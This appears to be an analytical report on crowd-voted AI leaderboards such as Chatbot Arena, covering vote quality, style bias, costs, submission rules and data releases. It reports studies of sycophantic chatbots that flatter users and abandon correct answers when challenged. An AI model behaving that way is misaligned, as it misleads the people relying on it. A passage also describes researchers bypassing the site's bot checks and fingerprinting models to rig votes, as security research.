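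A direct test for careless voting gives a lower figure. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports on two small arenas, the first of which ran partly at a conference on language models. The organisers mixed in battles where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 261 of the 269 checks. Someone who clicked one of the two answers at random would pass half the time, so the eight failures suggest that about 6% of votes were random. A conference crowd is probably more careful than the general public, and an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than a wrong date.

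LMSYS attributes most of the shortfall in the crowd's agreement with experts to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Overlooked errors are more worrying than random clicks because they bias votes in the same direction, towards models that are often convincingly wrong.

Some of the gap may not be error. The experts had instructions to check facts, so they may have put accuracy ahead of tone or brevity, but the visitor wrote the prompt and knew what the answer was for.

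The sample is too small to choose between these explanations. The paper is unclear about whether there were 160 battles in total or 160 for each pairing. If 160 is the total, each pairing had 80 battles and the eight-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points. If each pairing had 160, the margin is about 8 points. Only the 13-point gap between the crowd and the second expert on GPT-3.5-Turbo clearly exceeds the margin of error in both cases. The experts also came from the university where several of the platform's builders worked, so they may have shared the builders' ideas about what makes a good answer.

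### Newer relabelling

Later studies of this kind are also small, and their results depend on what the voters had to judge. *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) describes an arena where models animate a human figure as a set of moving dots. Two experts judged 150 battles blind and agreed with the voters 84.3% to 88.7% of the time. Voters gave OpenAI's o3 a win rate of 61.8% against Qwen3-32B, and the experts gave it 63.2% and 64.7%. With win rates this close to even, chance agreement would be only about 53%, so this is much better evidence of good judgement than the 2024 figures. The task is also easier, because voters can see whether a figure walks like a person and have no facts to check.

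In *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, three of the paper's authors reviewed a random sample of votes from the research community. Of the 133 votes in the final count, they judged 98 clearly reasonable, 23 acceptable although another choice was defensible, and 12 (9%) wrong. This low error rate may be an underestimate, because the reviewers had built the platform and saw each vote before judging it, which makes agreement more likely than if they had chosen independently.

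The harshest estimate comes from Surge AI, which sells human labelling and so competes with free voters. It reviewed 500 Chatbot Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Such cases show that confident errors can win, but not how often. Surge AI does not explain how it chose the votes or who reviewed them. If every vote and review had to favour one answer, random voting would produce about 50% disagreement, so the 52% figure would mean that voters did no better than chance. Counting ties as disagreements, or choosing the votes selectively, could also have produced it.

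### Careless, hostile and arbitrary votes

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) sorts poor votes into three kinds. Apathetic votes come from people who click at random because they came for free access to the models. Adversarial votes come from people trying to promote a particular model. Arbitrary votes come from people who do their best with a question with no clear winner.

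One study estimated how much apathetic voting distorts a ranking. It ranked 64 models using 55,000 public votes, treated that ranking as correct, and then replaced some of the votes with random ones. With 10% replaced, two of the three models it tracked moved five places. Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st and Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th, while Llama-2-7b stayed 21st.

Random votes spread evenly over all pairings do not change the underlying order of the models, so the changes in rank come from chance. Chance has a large effect when each model has only about 1,700 battles and its neighbours have similar scores. The results also look like chance, since Llama-2-13b fell two places with 5% random votes, then rose five with 10%. More votes would reduce the problem.

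Collecting more votes does not solve adversarial voting if attackers keep casting the same share of them. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that recognises a model's answers by checking whether each word is among those the model was likely to produce next. It identified at least 91% of the target models' answers and correctly rejected at least 86% of the others. In a simulation, giving the target model 10% of the votes moved each of the three models tested up at least four places, and Mistral-7b rose from 36th to 29th. An attacker might struggle to reach that share for a long-established model, but the platform shows new models more often.

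They also tested the live Chatbot Arena site on 13 October 2024, using a script that got past its bot checks and sent 100 prompts. The script voted only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking. About 20% of the answers came from models in the Yi-Lightning family, which its developer released two days later, so someone trying to promote a new model could have encountered it often.

To study arbitrary votes, Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to compare answers to questions such as how to improve the education system, with unlimited time. The students rated thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately. Their agreement was very low on Fleiss' kappa, where, as a percentage, 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement. The highest of the 20 values was 27, and five were below zero. The 2024 expert study reported higher agreement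 rates, but the gap narrows when they are corrected for chance in a similar way. The two Berkeley experts then score about 51 in one pairing and 16 in the other.

Zhao and colleagues do not regard arbitrary votes as mere noise. If careful people split evenly between two models on many ordinary questions, the models are about equally good at those questions, and the ranking should reflect that. But arbitrary votes make careless ones hard to detect. A platform cannot just discard voters who disagree with others, because conscientious voters disagree too. They suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of models with other people's, or asking voters to explain their choices, though this makes voting more work.

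Chatbot Arena has tried to detect careless voters from their voting patterns. An early method compared each user's votes with past votes on the same pairs of models. LMSYS tested it on 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal users. At the stricter setting, it caught 13 of the first group, missed the other 12, and wrongly flagged one normal user. In September 2025 the platform began removing votes from users with statistically unusual patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Filters like these work best on consistently careless voters and cannot catch a careful voter who believes a false answer.

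### Correcting for length and formatting

Visitors may also favour answers that look good. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asked why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. It introduced style control, which adds terms for the appearance of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

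Each $z_k$ compares the two answers on one feature: length, headers, bold text or lists. It is the difference between their values divided by the sum, then put on a common scale. Because the difference is relative, 520 words against 500 gives a much smaller value than 40 against 20. The fit estimates each $\gamma_k$ from the votes together with the strengths $\xi$. The strengths then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

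Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. An answer longer than its rival by one standard deviation of relative length gained the equivalent of 43 arena points. The three formatting features added 3 to 5 points each. These separate figures are not very reliable, because long answers usually contain more lists and headers. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

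| Model | Ordinary rank, August 2024 | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Style control began as an option and had become the default by August 2025. That month Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard, switching it back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit because style affected votes on search answers differently. The platform had also experimented with tone in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added the number of emojis and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the effects of style fairly stable between April and July 2025, so they did not fade over those months as voters gained experience.

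The most detailed recent evidence comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes on answers in French. When all the measured features were included in one statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. The figures were 8% for length and 17% for varied vocabulary. Between two equal models, 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of battles instead of 50%, or a lead of about 18 rating points, which is enough to matter on a crowded leaderboard. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard, which uses its own version of style control, the correction lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and dropped Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

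### Shared bias or legitimate taste

Whether these adjustments make a ranking more accurate depends on why visitors like long, formatted answers. A longer answer may be padded, or it may cover something the shorter one missed. Headings can make a weak answer look authoritative, but they also help readers find information. If better models tend to write fuller and clearer answers, style control underrates them. LMSYS acknowledged this, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and often more correct.

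Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with seven benchmarks that do not use votes. If style control removed only bias, the corrected ranking should match these benchmarks better. The ranking corrected for formatting matched all seven slightly worse, though each difference could be due to chance. The benchmarks test skills such as mathematics and coding, so they may miss qualities that matter in ordinary conversation. The result is still some reason to doubt that a style-controlled ranking is closer to true capability.

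Another of their findings suggests bias. Bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3% higher when they voted after several. Perhaps formatting impresses people less once they have engaged with the content. But visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ in other ways.

To test whether bold text itself wins votes or merely accompanies better answers, researchers could show visitors the same content with and without formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues still call for an experiment that varies presentation alone. Even if bold text does win votes, those votes may not be mistakes, since readers may have good reasons to want it. To find out, researchers would have to check whether people understand or use the formatted answers better.

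Some influences on votes are much easier to classify. In 2026 Chatbot Arena began turning some ordinary one-model chats into battles. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. It added a term for each effect to the Bradley–Terry fit. Nobody has a reason to prefer an answer for being on the left, so correcting for position removes no real preference. A visitor who overlooks a false statement is also making a mistake, and would presumably want to change the vote on learning of it, but counting words or headers can't detect false statements.

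### Flattery

The evidence that voters reward flattery is weaker than the evidence on length. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena and two other human preference datasets. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied on this measure. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so part of the apparent preference for flattery is good judgement.

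Experiments outside arenas have produced conflicting results on whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. But participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the standard version. Participants in the first study chose a companion for a personal conversation, while those in the second made decisions, which may explain the difference. Arena prompts include both kinds of request.

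Short conversations may also hide the harm a sycophantic model can do. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested chatbot personas by having users challenge their answers. After the challenges, 81.9% of the objective persona's answers were correct, compared with 8.7% of the strongly sycophantic persona's. To notice this weakness, an arena voter would have to challenge a correct answer, which takes a second turn, and only about 18% of prompts in LMArena's 2025 data came from multi-turn conversations.

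## What an arena costs, how long it takes and who can use it

Shared bias aside, the number of votes an arena needs depends mainly on how close the models are. By late 2026 the leading models were very close, so ranking them took many votes, and this accounts for much of the money and time an arena takes.

### How many votes it takes to separate two models

Between two nearly equal models, each point of arena score is worth about 0.144 percentage points of win rate. With $n$ decisive votes, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. A lead stands out from chance once it exceeds this margin, so two models that meet directly need about

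$$n \approx \left(\frac{681}{\text{gap in points}}\right)^2$$

decisive votes. Precision grows only with the square root of the number of votes, so halving the gap quadruples the votes needed.

| Gap in points | Predicted win rate | Decisive votes needed | Votes for an 80% chance of a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 | 380 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
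| 5 | 50.7% | 18,600 | 37,900 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 | 237,000 |

The table includes the last column because the third is optimistic. If the true gap only just equals the margin of error, the lead in the actual votes will fall short of it about half the time, and the result will be inconclusive. An 80% chance of a clear result takes roughly twice as many votes. About a quarter of the votes on the leading models are ties, so getting 4,600 decisive votes takes about 6,000 battles.

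These numbers are large compared with the votes real models collect. In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking with 1507 ± 5 after 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 (High) was second with 1505 ± 4 after 72,099, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The gap between them is two points, with a combined margin of about 6 points. Settling a two-point difference by direct battles would take more than the 99,288 votes the two models had in total.

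An arena does not need all those direct battles, because its scores also draw on battles with other models. But this indirect evidence is weaker. If A and B battle only other models, each score has its own chance error, so each model needs twice as many votes, or about 232,000 for a two-point gap. Those votes also improve the opponents' scores.

In mid-November, Fable 5 had an Arena score of 1504 after 45,469 votes, and Opus 4.6 (High) had 1503 after 84,375. At the rate they gained votes that autumn, it would take about two more years to confirm a two-point gap, and by then few people are likely to care which model was ahead. The new leaders, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, were no easier to separate. Carbon led by 4 points in mid-November, 5 on 18 November and 7 on 22 November, but the mid-November margin of error on the gap was about 11 points.

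A developer who cares about one kind of prompt needs enough votes within that category. In December 2025, one of Arena's narrower text rankings had 52,096 votes on 178 models. Its leader had 179 votes, so its score of 1503 was uncertain by ± 47 and its rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th. If a category makes up a twentieth of all prompts, reaching a given precision in it takes about twenty times as long as in the overall ranking.

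### The price of replacing the volunteers

Ni and colleagues estimate that evaluating one model on Chatbot Arena costs about 2,936 dollars, based on a price of 5 cents per vote on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. At that price, 2,936 dollars buys about 58,700 votes. According to LMSYS, the average model on Chatbot Arena had about 8,000 votes in January 2024, which would have cost 400 dollars. Ni and colleagues were comparing the costs of evaluating GPT-3.5-Turbo, a popular model, so their estimate may be higher because that model had attracted more votes.

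The cost depends on the precision someone wants. The table below applies the formula above to closely matched opponents whose scores are already known, and adds a second price for comparison.

| Votes | Margin of error in points | Cost at 5 cents a vote | Cost at 50 cents a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±22 | $50 | $500 |
| 3,000 | ±12 | $150 | $1,500 |
| 8,000 | ±8 | $400 | $4,000 |
| 58,720 | ±3 | $2,936 | $29,360 |

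Five cents is very little for a careful vote. The average answer in the 2024 data was 269 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so a voter comparing two answers had about 400 words to read. If reading and choosing take two minutes, 5 cents a vote comes to 1.50 dollars an hour. At 15 dollars an hour, each vote would cost 50 cents. The Berkeley experts who rejudged battles spent three to five minutes on each, which would cost between 75 cents and 1.25 dollars at the same wage. So Ni and colleagues probably assume more votes than most purposes require and too low a price for good ones.

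Dividing the cost by model also hides that each battle counts toward two models' scores. At 5 cents each, all 9,241,799 votes on the text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 would have cost about 462,000 dollars, or 1,080 dollars for each of the 427 models. A developer adding one new model to an established ranking benefits less from sharing battles, because the older models already have enough votes.

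The 2,936 dollars is an estimate of what it would cost to replace Chatbot Arena's volunteers with paid voters. Chatbot Arena has not paid its visitors to vote. They get free use of the models in return, including some that are expensive elsewhere. The estimate is useful to someone planning to pay for votes, but it is a poor guide to what Chatbot Arena spends.

### What the platform pays for

*Arena as Nielsen for LLMs*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, lists access to the models, computing and the statistical systems behind the rankings as costs of running the platform. The company must also pay its staff. Investors and paying customers fund these costs, and the public leaderboard is free to read.

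The cost of answers varies widely between models. Among the top 15 models on the text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, the median cost per task published by Arena ranged from 1 cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) to 46 cents for Claude Fable 5.1 (Max). If a task corresponds to one answer, 3,000 battles would cost about $30 in answers from Gemini and $1,380 in answers from Claude, not counting the opponents' answers. A task corresponds only roughly to one answer, however. In its agent ranking, for example, Arena tracks the cost of up to three tasks from one session. Medians also understate the total cost if a few long answers cost much more than the rest.

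For an expensive model, the answers can now cost far more than votes at 5 cents each. Claude Fable 5.1 costs 50 dollars per million output tokens at list price, so 46 cents pays for about 9,200 tokens, 34 times the length of the average answer in the 2024 data. Much of that output is probably reasoning that the model produces before the answer the visitor reads.

Free access attracts the crowd, but most of the use the platform pays for does not contribute to any one ranking. Sacra counts 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The text leaderboard had gathered only about nine million votes, since the platform also ranks models that search the web, write software and make images or videos.

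### How long 3,000 votes take

The waiting time depends on the arena's traffic and on how often it shows the model:

$$\text{days} = \frac{\text{votes needed}}{\text{battles per day} \times \text{model's share of battles}}$$

The text leaderboard gained 50,263 votes between 18 and 22 November 2026, or about 12,600 a day. A model's share of new votes can be estimated by comparing its vote counts in early September and mid-November, about ten weeks apart.

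Gemini 3.8 Flash (High), which was new in September, went from 5,125 votes to 62,675, or about 820 a day. That was 6.5% of the November traffic, and at that rate it would collect 3,000 votes in under four days. Claude Opus 4.6 (High), already well established, gained about 175 a day, or 1.4% of the traffic, and would need 17 days. Both are popular models near the top of the ranking, so other models could take longer than 17 days.

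Growth in traffic alone has not made the arena faster, because the number of models has grown about as much. In January 2024 the arena had roughly 1,500 battles a day and 50 models. Each battle involves two models, so an equal split would have given each model 60 votes a day, and 3,000 votes would have taken 50 days. By November 2026 traffic had grown about eightfold, but there were 427 models. An equal split would still give each about 59 votes a day, and 3,000 votes would take 51 days.

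Models now get results sooner because the arena concentrates its votes. It has retired many old models from battles, and its April 2026 rules (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026) mentioned extra battles for new and leading public models. This is a sensible use of scarce votes, but how soon a developer gets results now depends on the platform's decisions, and outside auditors have objected to how unequally it has shared out battles.

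The platform now also gathers votes by turning about 10% of one-model chat sessions into battles. Arena has counted these votes since 12 May 2026 and says they meaningfully increase the daily total and make ranks settle faster. Visitors can skip these votes, and the platform counts only those that pick a winner, not ties. The prompts in these sessions are longer, harder and more often about code, so some of the gain in speed comes from measuring something slightly different.

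The wait for a result also differs from one ranking to another. GPT-6 Astra (Max) entered the web-development ranking on 5 September 2026, the text ranking on 11 September and the search ranking on 13 October. A developer interested mainly in search would have waited more than five weeks longer than one interested in web development. The dates do not separate the time spent collecting votes from the time before testing began.

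Early scores seem reliable within their margins. Three models near the top of the early-September ranking had few votes then but many more by mid-November.

| Model | Early September | Mid-November | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1504 ± 11 (2,906 votes) | 1502 ± 5 (20,511 votes) | −2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1499 ± 10 (3,240 votes) | 1493 ± 6 (15,563 votes) | −6 |
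| Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1494 ± 9 (5,125 votes) | 1497 ± 4 (62,675 votes) | +3 |

None of the three scores moved by more than its original margin. Fable 5.1 fell from third place to seventh, but only because four newer models had entered above it. Three models are a small sample, and the later totals include the earlier votes, which makes the scores less likely to move. Still, a developer who only needs to know whether a model belongs near the top can get a useful answer from about 3,000 votes. The critics' complaint about slowness is stronger for developers comparing two versions of the same model, which may differ by only a few points.

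### Who can submit a model

Anyone can visit the site and vote as often as they like, but getting a model evaluated is harder. Ni and colleagues complain that developers can't run quick and easy evaluations on the arena because it is not directly accessible to the public. A developer can run a static benchmark at once on a new checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training). To use an arena, the developer needs the platform to add the checkpoint and visitors to judge it.

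The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, restrict the public leaderboard to "first-party foundation models" that are available to the general public worldwide. A model counts as available if its developer publishes the weights, sells access through a public API, or offers it in a public service such as ChatGPT. The April version did not include the words "first-party foundation" or require worldwide access. The change seems to exclude services open in only one country and companies that adapt another developer's model.

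A model can also appear on the leaderboard before its general release if visitors can already chat with it on the site. Its developer must publicly promise to release it within two weeks of the score's publication and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. The platform removes the model if the developer misses the deadline or releases a different model. All listed models must stay accessible for at least 30 days.

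The platform lists a model once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. LMArena's 2025 reply to outside critics, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, mentions an earlier threshold of 2,000 for models tested before release. A thousand votes give a margin of roughly 20 points. In the mid-November ranking, a model at 1490 with that margin would have overlapped the scores of every model from 4th place to 51st. The minimum is therefore enough to show that a model is competitive, but not to rank it with much precision.

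The rules differ for public and unreleased models. Once the platform starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and the platform publishes the score whatever it is. An unreleased model competes under a code name, and its developer can withdraw it at any time. The developer privately receives the results and conversation data, and the platform then removes the model. If the developer later releases the same model, the platform marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

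This arrangement can hide the wait from the public. Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) joined the text leaderboard on 2 September with a preliminary score and had 5,125 votes within the week. Under the platform's rules, the preliminary label means that some of those votes were cast before the model's release. A developer with access to private testing can therefore have a score ready for launch day.

In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several unreleased versions, "subject to our system's constraints". The current rules repeat that condition. Votes are limited, so a developer who is allowed to submit a model is not guaranteed a test. The rules require every battle to include at least one public model and reserve at least 20% of battles for public models only. Under those limits, if 12,600 battles a day were available, the arena could complete about three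 private tests of 3,000 votes each per day, or about 100 a month, across all developers. Large laboratories may want to test dozens of versions of a single model, so the platform has to decide whose tests to run. The critics argue that a few large companies have benefited most from private testing.

### Paying for an evaluation

Since September 2025 developers have also been able to buy evaluations from LMArena. Its announcement, *AI Evaluations*, offers detailed analysis based on the crowd's votes, representative samples of the underlying data, and contracts with committed delivery dates. The delivery dates address the complaint about slowness most directly. A given precision still requires the same number of votes, so meeting a date must depend on having enough visitors or giving the customer's model a large enough share of the battles.

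LMArena says it evaluates all models by the same method regardless of commercial interests and reserves a sizable portion of battles for public and open-source models. It offers flexible pricing to nonprofit institutions and developers who publish their models' weights. The announcement doesn't give typical delivery times or prices, so a small developer cannot tell from it whether the service is affordable.

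The service's annualized revenue was 100 million dollars in June 2026, more than three times its level in December, according to Constantin. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this revenue depends on customers' usage and is not recurring. At 5 cents each, all the votes on the text leaderboard would cost 462,000 dollars, and a year of revenue at the June rate would be more than 200 times that. The comparison is rough because the revenue also comes from other kinds of evaluation, but it suggests that customers are paying mainly for things an online task marketplace does not supply, such as prompts from real users, a large existing crowd, and a name that others trust.

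### Developers who ran their own comparisons

Private testing still does not suit a team that has to judge many versions of a model in quick succession. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, faced this problem while developing Command A, a model for businesses that it released in 2025. Separate teams trained expert versions for different skills, and Cohere combined them by averaging their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Making a new average took little time or computing power, but testing it took so much of both that evaluation became a significant bottleneck. Cohere used 500 separate measures to guide its choice of the final model.

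For one set of human comparisons, Cohere used 100 internal instruction-following prompts translated from English. Annotators compared Command A with competing models in nine languages that mattered to the company. During development, a team can use a fixed set like this whenever a new version is ready, choose the languages and tasks its customers need, and give every version the same prompts. Cohere was also wary of human ratings in general, because they vary from person to person and can be swayed by irrelevant features of an answer. A fixed set does not solve that problem, but it stops changes in the prompts from adding to it.

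However, 100 prompts give little precision. With one decisive judgement per prompt, the margin of error in each language is about 10 percentage points, or 68 points on the arena scale. That is enough to find a language in which a model is clearly weak, but not to choose between two good versions. Combining the nine languages helps less than using 900 different prompts would, because the same prompts appear in each language. Cohere also translated 500 difficult Chatbot Arena prompts into other languages and had a language model judge the answers instead of the arena's voters, which is cheaper but has its own accuracy problems.

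Sainz, Perez and colleagues at the University of the Basque Country built their own arena for *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), which examined how best to adapt an existing model to Basque. They trained 17 small experimental models on different combinations of Basque text and instructions in English and Basque, and one larger model. Chatbot Arena was not a realistic option for comparing them. In January 2024, each language other than English and Chinese made up less than 2% of its conversations, and few of its visitors could have judged whether an answer was in good Basque.

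The group recruited Basque speakers instead. In 14 days about 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes, an average of nearly eight each. Participants first gave their education and their level of Basque. They then wrote prompts and compared each pair of answers twice, once for content and once for language quality, with ties allowed. If the two judgements conflicted, they were also asked which answer was better overall. Chatbot Arena does not separate content from language quality, so it cannot distinguish a model that gives correct answers from one that only writes well.

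At 5 cents each, 12,890 votes would cost about 645 dollars, but that figure leaves out most of the work, which included building the site, keeping the models running and persuading people to take part. The group offered prizes for activity, which attracted more participants, but some voted carelessly or dishonestly to win. The researchers had to identify and ban them using simple rules and manual checks. Unpaid voters have less reason to cheat in this way, so paying for votes can lower their quality.

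The result was precise enough for the group's main question. If the experimental models, the original small model and two commercial competitors all appeared equally often, each took part in about 1,200 battles, which gives a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Sainz and colleagues found that training on ordinary Basque text could raise a model's arena score by more than 300 points when the model was trained on no other Basque material. An effect that large would have been clear with far fewer votes. Their larger model was competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest commercial models for Basque at the time. The group published the prompts, answers and votes, so other researchers can recompute the ranking or use the data to train better Basque models.

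## Vote logs: differences between voters and changes over time

Unlike the Basque arena, Chatbot Arena has released only part of its votes, in batches that contain different information.

### What the public can download

| Released | Battles | Text of prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 33,000 | Yes |
| May 2024 | Over 55,000 | Yes |
| August 2024 | 1,799,991 | No |
| July 2025 | About 140,000 | Yes |

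The first batch appeared with LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), when the platform had collected about 53,000 votes. The second was training data for a competition in which LMSYS (2024) and the data-science site Kaggle offered $100,000 in prizes for predicting which answers visitors would prefer. A small release followed in April 2025, during a dispute over a version of Llama 4 that Meta had customised to appeal to voters. Willison (2025) quotes the platform's promise to publish more than 2,000 battles for public review.

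The August 2024 log is by far the largest and covers the site's first sixteen months. For each battle it gives the models, the vote, the time, the language, the number of turns, the length of the answers and tags for features such as code. It also gives a scrambled identifier that the platform derives from the voter's internet address. Researchers can follow the same voter or pair of models over many months, but they cannot read what anyone asked.

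By contrast, the July 2025 release (LMArena, 2025) includes the full conversations from 17 April to 25 July and a number for each session, but doesn't identify voters. A researcher can read the answers and judge whether a vote was sensible, but cannot tell whether two sessions belonged to the same person.

Releasing more text would make the votes easier to check, but it would also help developers tune their models to the arena. Bansal and Maini (2025) warn in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that models may overfit to the formats and topics in the released conversations. The August 2024 log leaves out the text, which avoids most of this problem.

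### Recomputing a published ranking

LMSYS released the August 2024 log so that others could reproduce its leaderboard of that date. In December 2025 LMArena published Arena-Rank, the software that calculates its leaderboards, with an example that uses the July 2025 votes. Outsiders still do not have the votes behind current rankings. In April 2026 Arena released the full history of its published leaderboards. Anyone can now look up a model's rank on a past date, but the archive contains only scores and ranks, so readers cannot use it to check whether the votes supported them.

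The August 2024 and July 2025 releases together contain about 1.94 million battles, roughly a fifth of the 9.2 million votes on the text leaderboard of 22 November 2026. None of those battles involve the models at the top of that leaderboard.

To reproduce Arena's rankings, an outsider would need to have every vote and know which ones to discard. According to Arena, its filter for over-represented prompts removes about 10% of submitted votes. Another filter uses a language model to find and remove conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity. Arena also filters for unusual voting patterns, and an outsider could not reproduce that filter from the July 2025 release because the release does not identify voters.

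Arena also changes its rules. It revised its weighting of battles in July 2025 and its data pipeline in January 2026, and some scores moved each time. When it began counting votes from converted one-model chats in May 2026, it also started adding such votes from as far back as March, so scores could shift without anyone casting new votes. Category rankings also depend on how prompts are labelled. The share of prompts that LMArena classed as "instruction following" fell in 2025 largely because it had switched to a stricter language model for labelling them.

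### Looking for a repeatable comparison

An arena's vote collection cannot be repeated exactly because its visitors and prompts change. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the July 2025 data, notes that the same prompt almost never appears with more than one pair of models. Models that the platform has retired cannot receive new votes.

A partial substitute is to check whether earlier and later visitors judged the same way those models that stayed on the site unchanged. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, did this with the August 2024 log. Of its 129 models, 33 were dated versions that companies describe as fixed and 73 had published weights. The researchers excluded the other 23 because their names could refer to a changing model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models, from May 2023 to August 2024.

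For each vote, they estimated the chance that the visitor would choose "both are bad":

$$\text{BothBad} = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months} + \text{error}$$

BothBad is 1 if the visitor chose that button and 0 otherwise. Each pair of models has its own baseline, $\alpha$, so $\beta$ measures how verdicts on the same pair changed from month to month. If the arena simply started showing weaker pairs, the baselines would account for the difference and $\beta$ would not rise.

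### Harsher verdicts, similar preferences

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a margin of error of about 0.35 points.

The simplest evidence for this trend comes from fourteen pairs that each had at least 50 votes between May and October 2023 and at least 50 between February and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month.

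The direction of the trend is more certain than its speed. Visitors cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and a typical vote compared a pair that was on the site for only about two months. The main estimate therefore combines many short periods. Pairs that visitors judged over at least six months show a slower rise of 1.10 points a month.

In 2024 the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The additional votes replaced decisive votes, while the share of ties hardly changed. When visitors picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and that share had no upward or downward trend in 2024.

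This is good evidence that preferences between models were fairly stable, but not precise enough to rank closely matched models. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the log, the margin of error on the change in the stronger model's share was ±1.9 percentage points. At a win rate of two-thirds, that is about 15 points on the arena scale, more than the gap between many neighbours on the leaderboard. The figure also pools many pairs, so some models could have gained while others lost.

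Preferences between models were less stable in 2023 and held steady only in the later part of the log. In the log's first months, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level. From December onwards it was 4 to 6 points below that level. Only about 105,000 of the votes on unchanged pairs date from 2023, and the earliest ones involve a small set of models, so the fall may be weak evidence about arenas in general.

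### Prompts, servers and page design

The models did not change, but visitors might have asked harder questions, companies might have run the models differently, or a new page design might have encouraged people to click "both are bad". Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in ways that should shrink the trend if one of these explanations were right.

| Votes included or adjustment made | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
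|---|---|
| All unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for language, code, mathematics and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with one turn | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models with published weights only | 2.12 |
| Models with stable answer length only | 1.16 |
| Only changes between updates to the battle page | 1.03 |
| Last week of the log removed | 1.56 |

Harder prompts seem to explain little of the rise. The difficulty tags are comparable over time because LMSYS had one language model label all the prompts by the same criteria. The trend also appeared in each of the seven most common languages. However, the tags describe a prompt only roughly, and the log has no text for comparing identical questions. A small set of frequently repeated prompts gave a similar estimate of 1.61 points a month, but its margin of error was wide enough to include no change.

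To allow for differences the tags miss, the researchers calculated how much influence unrecorded features of the prompts would need to explain the trend. The standard assumption is that a complete description of the prompts could explain at most 2.6% of the variation in votes. Under that assumption, the unrecorded features would need 36 times the influence of the recorded ones. If a complete description could explain 10%, they would need only 2.7 times the influence. Unrecorded changes in prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but the evidence against that explanation is weaker than the figure of 36 suggests.

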